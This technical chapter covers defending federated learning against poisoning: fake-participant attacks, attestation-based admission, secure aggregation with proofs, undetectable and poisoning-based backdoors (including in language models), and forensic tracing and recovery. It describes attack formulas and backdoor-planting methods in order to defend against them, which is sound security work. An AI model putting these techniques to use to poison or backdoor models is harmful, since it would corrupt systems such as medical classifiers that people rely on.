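To compromise genuine phones, an attacker has to get past their security software or pay for access to phones that someone else has infected. Cao and Gong (2022) point out in *MPAF* that faking phones is much cheaper. With a free emulator, which imitates Android phones on an ordinary computer, an attacker can run many fake phones at once and fully control each one.

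Invented phones hold no real data, so the attacker knows only the model that the server sends out. That is enough for an attack on general accuracy. The attacker picks a useless model w′, such as one with random parameters, and in every round each fake participant sends

Δ = λ · (w′ − w),

where w is the current shared model and λ is a large number. As in PoisonedFL, the fakes push consistently from round to round, so their effects add up.

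Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 genuine participants and added fakes. With plain averaging, ten fakes reduced the model to random guessing on all three datasets. The trimmed mean resisted better, but on records of customer purchases 100 fakes still cut its accuracy by 32 per cent and 250 fakes by 49 per cent, even though the server knew exactly how many values to discard. On pictures of clothing, the trimmed mean combined with norm clipping achieved at best 68 per cent accuracy with 100 fakes, compared with 85 per cent without an attack.

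These results weaken the argument by Shejwalkar and colleagues that an attacker could realistically control far less than 1 per cent of a large system. Their estimate is based on the cost of breaking into genuine phones, which an attacker with an emulator avoids. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) places the attack at the simplest end of its spectrum because it requires little knowledge or ability.

### Admission in five steps

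The attack works only if the server accepts anyone who asks to take part. The ten hospitals can prevent this with an admission procedure built from the checks they already use for their own training jobs:

1. At enrolment, the research institute confirms that the applicant is a real hospital, signs a contract with it and issues one certificate. A member of staff approves each application, because this step determines how many participants an attacker can have.
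2. Whenever a hospital's training job connects, it proves that it holds the private key for that certificate. The server proves its own identity in return.
3. The machine running the job sends an attestation report showing that it has loaded the approved training program. The program signs the finished update with a key that exists only inside the protected machine. Without that signature, a hospital could run the approved program for the report and then send other numbers.
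4. In each round, the policy engine checks the certificate, the report and the hospital's status. It then issues a credential for a single update to the current model, so no hospital can send two.
5. If a check fails or somebody finds evidence of tampering, the policy engine puts the hospital in quarantine. It refuses the hospital's updates until staff have found the cause and the machine has passed attestation again.

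Intel designed its OpenFL system for the third step, according to Daly and colleagues. Participants train inside SGX-protected areas, and the server checks which code they ran before it uses their updates.

Quarantining hospitals can halt training in a small project. If the hospitals' software will not unmask a sum of fewer than eight updates, three quarantines are enough. Someone who wants to stop the project could therefore try to get honest hospitals quarantined.

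The keyboard company can't sign contracts with a million phone owners, but it can require a signature from each phone, made with a key that the manufacturer built into the hardware. An emulator doesn't have such a key, so an attacker would need real phones. If a second-hand phone costs $50, adding 10,000 of them to the company's million would cost $500,000. Without this check, a single computer can imitate many phones for almost nothing. The company should also limit the number of updates it accepts per key, because an attacker who extracts one key could otherwise use it for any number of fake phones. However, owners of phones without such a key can't take part, and the company gains a way to recognise individual phones, which cross-device systems normally avoid.

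None of the five steps stops the technician who marks 500 tumour scans and labels them "no tumour", because the hospital still passes every check. However, the third step limits a compromised hospital to this kind of data poisoning, unless somebody has extracted the machine's attestation key or found a flaw in the program.

### Two designs that combine the architectures

*Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (Singh, Roy and So, 2025) combines admission checks with a filter for suspicious updates. The participants are industrial devices that jointly train a model to detect network intrusions. Before every round, each device sends a token signed by its Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip. The token contains the device's identity, the time, a random number and a measurement of its software. A regional server verifies the token and checks that the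 device's trust score is above 0.6.

New devices start with a score of 0.7 and gain 0.02 for each round in which their update looks better than average. If a device fails attestation or the filter removes its update, the server halves the score. No score can exceed 1, so a single failure leaves the device at 0.5 or lower and puts it in quarantine. It can return with a score of 0.65 after passing attestation five times in a row. This rule is sensible for infected software, but a device with approved software and false labels can pass all five checks without correcting the labels.

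The filter uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input feature contributes to a model's answers. The server calculates these contributions for each participant's model and discards any update whose contributions differ unusually from a reference. Singh and colleagues simulated 100 devices with heterogeneous data from three public collections of network traffic. The attackers flipped labels, manipulated gradients or planted backdoors. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, on one of the collections.

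| Method | No attack | 30% of devices flip labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 94.2 | 67.8 |
| Averaging with attestation | 94.3 | 68.1 |
| Averaging with the SHAP filter | 97.1 | 91.4 |
| FLAME | 96.4 | 90.1 |
| Full design | 97.8 | 93.2 |

Attestation improved accuracy under attack by only 0.3 points, well within the standard deviation of more than 2 points for plain averaging. A small gain is expected, because devices with valid chips and approved software can still flip labels. Attestation is meant to stop impersonation and replayed tokens, and Singh and colleagues report that it detected 100 per cent of these attacks, though they used software that imitates a TPM instead of real chips. The check took only 0.4 of the 28.2 seconds in a round.

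The backdoor results are harder to use because the paper reports the same two figures once for 20 per cent of devices being malicious and once for 30 per cent. The backdoor worked on 8.7 per cent of attempts with the full design and 87.3 per cent with plain averaging.

Singh and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt to the filter. One kept its feature contributions close to those of the previous model and still reduced accuracy by 12.3 per cent, more than twice the loss of 4.6 points in the table. The comparison is rough because the researchers don't state how many devices this attacker controlled. Another made very small changes each round, which the filter did not detect, and accuracy had dropped 7.3 per cent after 50 rounds. When 40 per cent of devices colluded to make their contributions look normal, accuracy fell to 78.4 per cent. The advantage over FLAME therefore applies to attackers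 who do not adapt to the filter.

*Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (Puppala, 2026) applies a similar design to devices that people add to their cars after buying them. The system uses much the same evidence to decide whether a device may install new software and whether to accept a participant's update to the shared model. A validator scores each update from 0 to 1, based on its length and direction, its effect on accuracy, the device's attestation and the participant's history. It accepts updates that score above 0.62, rejects those below 0.45 and gives those in between less weight.

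The evaluation uses only synthetic data, 144,000 five-minute records from 240 imaginary devices. The participants are 12 vendors, about eight of which take part in each round. Compromised vendors enlarge harmful gradients and label intrusions as harmless. When they made up 20 per cent of a round, the finished model detected 84.2 per cent of intrusions under this design and 72.1 per cent under the trimmed mean. Puppala reports 69.0 per cent for plain averaging in one place and 61.2 per cent in another. The validator accepted 18.7 per cent of the compromised updates and 88.9 per cent of the honest ones. The design also clips updates, and the plain-averaging baseline apparently did not, so part of the advantage over plain averaging may come from clipping alone.

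Puppala warns that the exact numbers may not transfer to real fleets, and leaves attackers who adapt to the validator to future work. Nobody has yet tested the 0.62 threshold against an attacker who aims to score just above it. The design also includes secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, but the validator needs to know the length and direction of every update. Puppala could ignore this contradiction in the evaluation because secure aggregation was only simulated, but a real system has to resolve it.

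### What the masks hide

In the masking example, three participants with the values 5, 7 and 9 sent the messages 0, 94 and 27, and the server learned only the sum, 21. Suppose participant 3 is malicious and replaces its 9 with 60. Its message is now 60 − 64 − 18 = −22, or 78 modulo 100, which looks no more suspicious than 27 did. The server gets the sum 72 and can't tell whether one participant sent 60 or all three sent 24. It can't take the median, calculate Krum's distances or shrink the 60 to a permitted size. The SHAP filter would fail too, because the server would have to read each participant's model to test it.

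The hospitals could reveal a little more to the server, prove facts about their hidden updates, or have a program in protected hardware inspect them.

### Sums of small groups

The simplest compromise is to divide the participants into groups and run secure aggregation within each group. The server then applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the group averages. This is the bucketing method with masks inside each bucket. The table shows the options for ten hospitals, one of which is compromised and may reveal its own update to the server.

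| Groups | Sums the server sees | Share of sums the attacker can spoil | Honest updates still mixed in the attacker's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10 | 1 | 100% | 9 |
| Two of 5 | 2 | 50% | 4 |
| Two of 3 and one of 4 | 3 | 33% | 2 or 3 |
| Five of 2 | 5 | 20% | 1 |

Five pairs give the rule the most sums to compare, but the attacker can recover its partner's entire update. Groups of three and four are the smallest that prevent this and still leave the honest groups in the majority. But a sum of two or three updates does little to hide the individual updates, and the median can discard honest hospitals' updates along with the attacker's.

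Keeping the same groups throughout is safer. If the groups change, the server can compare overlapping sums and may be able to estimate individual updates, because a hospital's updates are often similar from one round to the next. The drawback of fixed groups is that the same honest hospitals share the attacker's group in every round.

Grouping also multiplies the influence of a few compromised phones. If 1 per cent of phones are malicious and each group has 20 members, about 18 per cent of groups (1 − 0.99²⁰) contain at least one malicious phone.

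### Proving that a hidden number is small

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, keep a single sum over all participants and make each one prove that its hidden update stays within a limit. Their method uses commitments. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it. To commit to the value v, a participant chooses a secret random number r and computes

C = gᵛ · hʳ,

where g and h are public numbers. In a simple version, everyone keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime.

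With g = 2, h = 3 and the prime 23, which is far too small for real use, a commitment to 5 with r = 4 is 2⁵ × 3⁴ = 2,592, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23. A commitment to 7 with r = 2 is 2⁷ × 3² = 1,152, which leaves 2. Multiplying the two remainders gives 32, which leaves 9, and a commitment to 5 + 7 = 12 with r = 4 + 2 = 6 also leaves 9. The server can therefore multiply all the commitments and check the result against the sum it received, without learning any individual value.

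RoFL uses the masks as the random numbers and adds a term that lets the server check that the masks add up correctly. The original masking protocol protects privacy but not correctness, so without this check a participant could garble the sum by using the wrong masks.

Each participant also attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that the committed numbers respect the limit without revealing anything else about them. If the limit is 10, participant 3 can't produce a valid proof for 60, and the server discards its message. It can only send values from −10 to 10, so the sum of all three values stays between 2 and 22.

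The server has to choose the limit without seeing the updates. Lycklama and colleagues suggest that participants report the length of their updates, which reveals very little, and that the server set the limit at about 1.5 times the median length. Participants who lie about their length can't move the median far unless they make up about half of all participants.

RoFL uses a type of proof called Bulletproofs. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), their size grows only with the logarithm of the number of model parameters, but the computing time needed to produce and check them grows in direct proportion to that number.

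*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows more kinds of checks. The server can enforce any public rule that can be written as additions and multiplications, such as a comparison with a public reference update. Each participant splits its update and a proof into secret shares and gives them to the other participants, who check the proof together under the server's supervision. The server uses an error-correcting code to get the right answer even if some checkers lie. The rule can examine only one update at a time, so it can't be Krum or the median, which compare private updates with each other.

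EIFFeL removes invalid updates and continues with the rest. If it could only detect them, it would have to abandon the round, and a single attacker could block training indefinitely. But EIFFeL works only if fewer than about a third of the participants are malicious. For ten hospitals, the exact limit is two, and with that setting any three hospitals could reconstruct another hospital's update by pooling their shares of it.

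With 100 participants, 10 of them malicious, a round of training on handwritten digits took 2.4 seconds. Each participant's work grows with m × n × d, where m is the number of malicious participants the system should withstand, n the number of participants and d the number of parameters. Each phone in a round of 1,000 with protection against ten attackers would therefore do roughly 1,000 times as much work as each hospital in a round of ten with protection against one. ACORN, a later protocol, also combines secure aggregation with proofs that hidden inputs stay within a limit.

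### Why a small update can still be malicious

A proof of bounded size shows that an update is no longer than the limit, but contains no information about the labels used to produce it. The technician's 500 mislabelled scans go through the normal training program and produce an update of ordinary length, so the hospital can supply a valid proof for it.

Lycklama and colleagues tested how well a limit on update size prevents backdoors. In their test with handwritten digits, the server chose 30 of 3,383 participants per round. Without the limit, a single attacker could plant a backdoor in one round by enlarging its update 30 times. The limit stopped this completely. They then let one attacker take part in every round. When it tried to make the model read every 7 as a 1, the backdoor's success rate stayed below 10 per cent, because honest participants had many sevens to correct the error. When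 it targeted only sevens written in the European style, which few participants had, the success rate reached 50 per cent after 75 rounds. A similar attack on photographs, which targeted the planes of one airline, took 500 rounds.

For these rare targets, attackers who followed the protocol and only mislabelled their data did at least half as well as those who manipulated their updates. Proofs about the size of an update cannot stop attackers who only mislabel data. Lycklama and colleagues consider such persistent attacks unlikely among phones, because an attacker would have to compromise more than 1 per cent of them to take part often enough. A compromised hospital, however, takes part in every round, so it would reach 75 rounds early in a normal training run.

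### Inspection inside protected hardware

A program in a trusted execution environment can read every update, apply any aggregation rule and release only the result. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes the design on which Google's newest Gboard system is based. Each phone encrypts its contribution and attaches an access policy that lists the programs allowed to process it. Before uploading, the phone checks that this policy and the key server's software appear in a public log. In the version Daly and colleagues describe, the policy contains the complete Python training program.

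The system also controls how often a program runs. If an operator could repeat a round with fresh noise each time, averaging the results would gradually remove the noise. The key server therefore records how far training has progressed. Suppose the program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It is allowed to restart from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because that would release the round 200 model a second time.

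Unlike masks, this design keeps its privacy guarantee for a real phone even if the operator has faked every other participant, because the protected program clips each contribution and adds the full amount of noise itself.

It may also help against poisoning. The new Gboard system computes the updates itself, so a compromised phone can submit false text but can't craft an update. The ten hospitals could keep their scans on site, send encrypted updates and have the protected program combine them by centred clipping. However, Daly and colleagues report no tests against poisoning. Fake phones could still upload false text in bulk, so the company would need to control which phones it admits.

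The main drawback is dependence on the hardware. Eichner and colleagues leave physical attacks on the chip and side channels, such as observing memory access patterns, out of scope, and say they know of no remedy for physical attacks. They hope to combine protected hardware with cryptographic protocols later. Model size is another limit. Google has used the system for models of up to 10 million parameters, and Daly and colleagues expect much larger ones to need graphics processors. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) nevertheless suggests that large language models could be trained this way.

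The hospitals can't combine this inspection with their masks, because the protected program has to see each update unmasked. An administrator at the institute who broke the machine's protection could then read all ten updates. If the hospitals worry more about the institute than about each other, they should keep the masks and use length proofs, which are practical for ten participants. If they worry more about a compromised hospital, inspection in protected hardware is the better choice, as long as someone other than the institute administers the machine.

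## Testing the defences and recovering from poisoning

The same rule for combining updates can resist poisoning in one team's experiments and fail in another's, so the ten hospitals and the keyboard company have to attack their own systems before they release a model. They also need a plan for dealing with backdoors found after release, because no test will catch every one.

### A test plan for both systems

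The research institute can't copy the scans to a laboratory, so it can run the real federation in a separate test environment, where one hospital's training software simulates an attacker and no model can reach the registry. The keyboard company can simulate phones with public posts, giving each phone the posts of one author.

| | Ten hospitals | Keyboard company |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | none, one and two hospitals, with each taking a turn | none, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per cent of phones, and 10 per cent to represent fakes |
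| Participation | every round | whenever the server happens to draw them |
| Data | each hospital's own scans | each author's own posts |
| Attacks | false labels, updates just inside the permitted size, one enlarged update | the same, plus fake phones without real data |
| Results to report separately | every hospital | each regional variety of the language, and the worst-served tenth of users |

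With three attacks and three repetitions of each, letting every hospital attack alone takes 90 training runs.

Testers playing the attackers should know the aggregation rule and its settings, and should adjust their attack after each run. The test report should give the result of their most successful attack, since a real attacker would use that one. Testers should also add the mark to the raw scan, before the software normalises it, because that is how an altered image reaches a deployed model. Dao and colleagues found that most published attacks add the mark after normalisation.

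For every run, the testers record:

- accuracy on ordinary scans, including in a run with the defence and no attacker;
- backdoor success, the share of marked tumour scans that the model calls healthy, alongside the same share for a model that nobody attacked;
- accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital;
- the backdoor's lifespan, which Dao and colleagues define as the number of rounds after the attack ends in which success stays above 50 per cent;
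- the share of honest updates that the defence rejects when there is no attacker.

An attack that succeeds more often can have a shorter lifespan. In BackFed's tests on photographs, a fixed mark succeeded more often during the attack under the trimmed mean than under plain averaging, but it survived for only 20 rounds, compared with 263 under plain averaging. The hospitals can use lifespan to judge whether expelling an attacker and continuing to train would clean the model.

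Small hospitals need enough test scans. With 50 scans, an accuracy of 90 per cent has a standard error of about 4 points, so a drop of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

### When accuracy stays at 95 per cent

Suppose the classifier gets 1,900 of 2,000 test scans right both before and after a new hospital joins. Its accuracy is still 95 per cent, but if none of those scans has the attacker's mark, the new model could miss every marked tumour.

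In a test by Jia and colleagues, an attack on a model for handwritten digits lowered its accuracy from 96.0 to 95.8 per cent, while the backdoor worked on 95 per cent of marked images. In another test, on small photographs, accuracy rose from 83.7 to 84.3 per cent under an attack that succeeded 95.6 per cent of the time.

The hospitals should therefore take 300 tumour scans that the model classifies correctly, add the mark and count how many answers change. If none change, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the mark works on fewer than 1 per cent of such scans, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The test doesn't rule out other marks that nobody has thought to try.

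### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an inspector sometimes cannot find an unknown trigger by examining the finished model. Their attacker trains the whole model for a customer and keeps a secret key, which makes it possible to change the model's answer to any input by altering that input slightly. The proofs apply to inspectors whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

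| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | any classifier | two kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random features |
| What the inspector can see | the model's answers | all parameters, the training data and the random numbers used |
| What the inspector can't do | find an input on which the model differs from the original | distinguish the model from an honestly trained one |
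| Assumption | one-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | certain lattice problems are hard for one kind of network, the "planted clique" problem for the other |

In the signature backdoor, the attacker adds a mechanism that treats one part of the input as a message and another as its digital signature. If the signature is valid, the mechanism overrides the model's answer. An inspector has practically no chance of guessing a valid signature. Someone who reads the parameters might notice the mechanism but still couldn't trigger it.

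One of the random-feature networks computes features of the form

cos(2π(g · x + b)),

where x is the input and g and b are random. Training adjusts only the weights that combine these features. The attacker draws the g's from a rigged distribution that looks random, chosen so that adding the key to x shifts every cosine by about half a turn. A feature of cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81 becomes cos(2π × 0.6) = −0.81. Since every feature changes sign, their weighted sum does too, and "tumour" becomes "no tumour". The attacker follows the prescribed training in every other respect.

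The proof for inspectors who can read the parameters doesn't extend to deep image classifiers or language models, and neither proof implies that every backdoor is undetectable. A compromised hospital also differs from the attacker the theorem assumes, because it contributes updates to a shared model instead of training one alone. The theorem is more relevant to the supplier of the starting model, whom the hospitals already distrust.

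Further training may not remove such a supplier's backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The hospitals would probably notice if the whole model were rebuilt this way, because all their updates in the first round would be zero. Researchers do not yet know whether a random-feature backdoor can be made to survive further training.

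Defenders have better prospects against backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of poisoned data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that if training can teach a model the attacker's trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples can learn the rule by the same procedure. He tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, attackers installed it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy and defenders reconstructed it with 85 to 93 per cent. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, neither side did better than guessing.

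This result covers the technician who mislabels marked scans, but not a hospital that manipulates its update directly. The defender also needs representative triggered examples, which the hospitals lack until somebody discovers the backdoor. Kaneko obtained some by searching a poisoned model for likely triggers. This worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two strings of text, and mostly failed when it required ten. The search also relied on knowing which response the attacker wanted, which a real inspector might not know.

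Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk without looking for the backdoor. The hospitals could generate the random starting parameters jointly, so that no single party chooses them, but then they couldn't start from a ready-trained model. They could also add random noise to several copies of each scan and average the model's answers. This neutralises changes much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger change, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

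### Recovery in order

Suppose a radiologist notices that the model has called a scan with an obvious tumour healthy, and that the scan has a small mark in one corner. The hospitals should then:

1. Stop the training rounds, take the model out of use on the wards and preserve all logs and stored updates.
2. Return to an earlier model, if one is safe enough. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, point out that the server doesn't know in which round the attack began, so the previous version may be poisoned too. The hospitals can now add the mark to test scans and go back through the saved models until it has no effect. The model they find is a stopgap, because the attacker may have planted other triggers.
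3. Identify the source of the harmful updates.
4. Revoke the source's access and remove its influence from the model.
5. Retrain, repeat the whole test plan, and sign and release the new model.

### Tracing the source

FLForensics, a tracing method by Jia and colleagues, starts from one misclassified scan. During training, the server stores the shared model and every participant's update at regular checkpoints, by default every tenth round. Afterwards it calculates how much each participant pushed the model towards the wrong answer:

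sᵢ = −Σₜ ηₜ · ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · Δᵢₜ.

Here x is the marked scan, y is the wrong answer "no tumour", and ℓ is the error the model would have if y were correct. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that increases this error, so a participant whose updates Δᵢₜ pointed the opposite way gets a high score.

An honest hospital with many healthy patients also pushes the model towards "no tumour" and can get a high score. The server therefore calculates a second score, s′, with a random image in place of the marked scan. The hospital with many healthy patients scores highly on both, while the attacker scores highly mainly on the marked scan. In this invented example, each hospital forms its own group:

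| Hospital | Score s, marked scan | Score s′, random image | s′/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 0.13 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 1.17 |
| C | −1 | 0 | – |

The method clears C because C's first score is negative. It then pools A and B, which gives (1 + 7)/(8 + 6) = 0.57, and flags every group with a ratio at or below that value, which in this case is only A.

This rule flags someone whenever any group has a positive first score, because at least one ratio must be at or below the pooled one. Before using it, the hospitals must check that the mistake wasn't an ordinary error. Jia and colleagues treat a mistake as ordinary if all the suspicious groups have ratios between 0.2 and 5. This check correctly identified 48 of 50 triggered inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary errors.

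FLForensics was tested on five datasets and three attacks, with 20 per cent of participants malicious. It classified every participant correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations of dataset and attack. In the other four, it wrongly flagged at most 3.8 per cent of honest participants and missed at most 12.5 per cent of attackers. When the data were more heterogeneous than in the main tests, it missed 15 per cent of attackers.

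Attackers who poisoned only a fifth of their updates, chosen at random, were harder to detect. The method missed 35 per cent of these attackers, and their backdoor worked 20 per cent of the time. Jia and colleagues regard such attacks as much less effective, but a hospital could not accept a mark that hides one tumour in five. The method also fails against attacks on general accuracy.

Its formal guarantee is that a malicious participant's score s is at least as high as that of an honest participant with few examples of the target label, and that the malicious participant's difference s′ − s is no larger than any honest participant's. The proof assumes that everyone takes part at every checkpoint, that the comparison image is a genuine one with the target label, and that the error changes linearly near the current model. It also defines an attack as updates that favour the wrong answer on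 the marked scan more than honest updates do. The proof doesn't guarantee that the grouping step will pick out the right participants, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may fail in practice.

Nobody has tested the method on ten participants. In the experiments, its grouping step required at least seven members per group, so the method would treat a lone attacker as an outlier and assess it separately. The hospitals would have only ten pairs of scores, so they could inspect them by eye.

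The hospitals can easily store what they need. A model with 5 million parameters takes up about 20 megabytes, so 100 checkpoints, each containing the shared model and ten updates, need about 22 gigabytes. The keyboard company would have to store every round, because most phones take part only once. For a model of the same size, 1,000 rounds with 1,000 phones per round would need about 20 terabytes.

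### Removing the source's influence

The simplest way to recover is to train a new model without the source of the poisoning. Jia and colleagues did this after FLForensics had identified 18 of 20 attackers. Accuracy rose from 81.9 to 82.8 per cent, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 17.4 to 5.6 per cent.

Retraining is a burden for phones, so Cao and colleagues designed FedRecover to do most of the work on the server. It takes a list of malicious participants from some other method and replays the training without them. The server can't just reuse the honest participants' old updates, because they computed those on a poisoned model. In the experiments, doing so gave a model that was little better than guessing. FedRecover instead corrects each stored gradient:

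new gradient ≈ old gradient + H × (new model − old model),

where H estimates how quickly the gradient changes as the model changes. Suppose a participant sent a gradient of 0.6 when a parameter stood at 2.0, and H is 0.5. If the parameter now stands at 1.6, the server estimates the gradient as 0.6 + 0.5 × (1.6 − 2.0) = 0.4.

To keep errors from building up, participants compute real gradients in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, the last five rounds and whenever an estimate looks abnormal. Excluding the abnormal cases, this is 222 of 2,000 rounds. In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 participants planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover and full retraining both cut the backdoor's success rate to 1 per cent, with an overall error of 7 per cent, but FedRecover required 88 per cent less work from participants.

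Cao and colleagues prove that the recovered model approaches the one full retraining would produce if the server has identified every attacker, uses plain averaging and estimates the gradients exactly. The proof also requires an error function with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally don't have. The server must store the updates from all rounds, which took up to 200 gigabytes in the tests and would take roughly 100 terabytes for a million participants who each join 100 rounds of training a small network.

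The hospitals have little reason to use FedRecover, because there are only ten participants and they have proper computers. FedRecover's main tests also used one small training step per round, whereas the hospitals take many. Full retraining is also easier to explain to a regulator. The keyboard company's problem is that many of the original phones may be unavailable when the server requests real gradients.

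The server can instead train the poisoned model further on clean data that it holds. In Cao and colleagues' tests on digits, this needed about 1,000 clean examples to match FedRecover, and it worked much worse when those examples had a different mix of digits from the participants' data.

Excluding a whole hospital also removes its unpoisoned scans. If one labelling account caused the poisoning, the hospital can correct that account's labels and rejoin the retraining. FedRecover could also help an honest hospital that withdraws and wants its data's influence removed from the model.

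### What secure aggregation costs the investigators

FLForensics and FedRecover both need individual updates, but secure aggregation gives the server only sums. The server can't trace poisoning to any hospital from a single sum over all ten. If the hospitals mask their updates in groups of three or four, the server can score each group and narrow the search to the members of a suspicious one.

Each hospital could keep its own updates and disclose them after an incident, but the attacker could then submit a harmless substitute. In the masking example where participant 3 sent 60 instead of 9, the recorded sum was 72. If participant 3 later claims to have sent 9, the disclosed values add up to only 21, so the server knows that a participant is lying but can't tell which one. Commitments like those in RoFL solve this by letting the server check each disclosed update against the commitment its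 sender made at the time. Disclosure still exposes old updates to gradient inversion, so the hospitals should give them to an outside investigator instead of the institute.

The hospitals can also search for the source of the backdoor without disclosing anything. They train ten new models, leaving out a different hospital each time, and check which model lacks the backdoor. Every sum covers nine hospitals, above their minimum of eight. The search finds false labels still in a hospital's data, but not an attacker who behaves honestly during the search. Each run should start from a different random model. Otherwise the institute could subtract one run's first sum from another's and learn the difference between two hospitals' updates.

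The keyboard company usually can't trace a phone at all. It can go back to an earlier model, tighten admission and train again.

### Credentials, signatures and records

Once the evidence points to one hospital, the institute revokes that hospital's certificate and the policy engine closes its sessions. The hospital replaces every credential that the intruder could have reached, including those for labelling accounts, before it applies for a new certificate.

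The poisoned model's signature remains valid because the file hasn't changed since the release program signed it. A server on the wards would therefore accept the file again if somebody restored it from a backup. The institute should publish a signed list of withdrawn models' hashes, and every server should check that list before loading a model. The institute should sign the replacement only after the new tests, and notify everyone who received the old model, including anyone who used it to train another model.

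Most of this depends on records that the hospitals must start keeping before the first round:

- the starting model, the training code and the settings, with their hashes;
- the shared model from every round;
- individual updates from regular checkpoints or, under secure aggregation, the sums and commitments, with each hospital keeping its own updates;
- the participants in each round, with their certificates and attestation reports;
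- each hospital's ledger of scans and labels;
- the recipients of every released model.

Storing updates creates a privacy risk. Cao and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both acknowledge that an intruder who breaks into the server after training could read updates that would otherwise have been discarded. The hospitals should encrypt the stored updates, keep the key away from the training server and agree on a date for deleting them.
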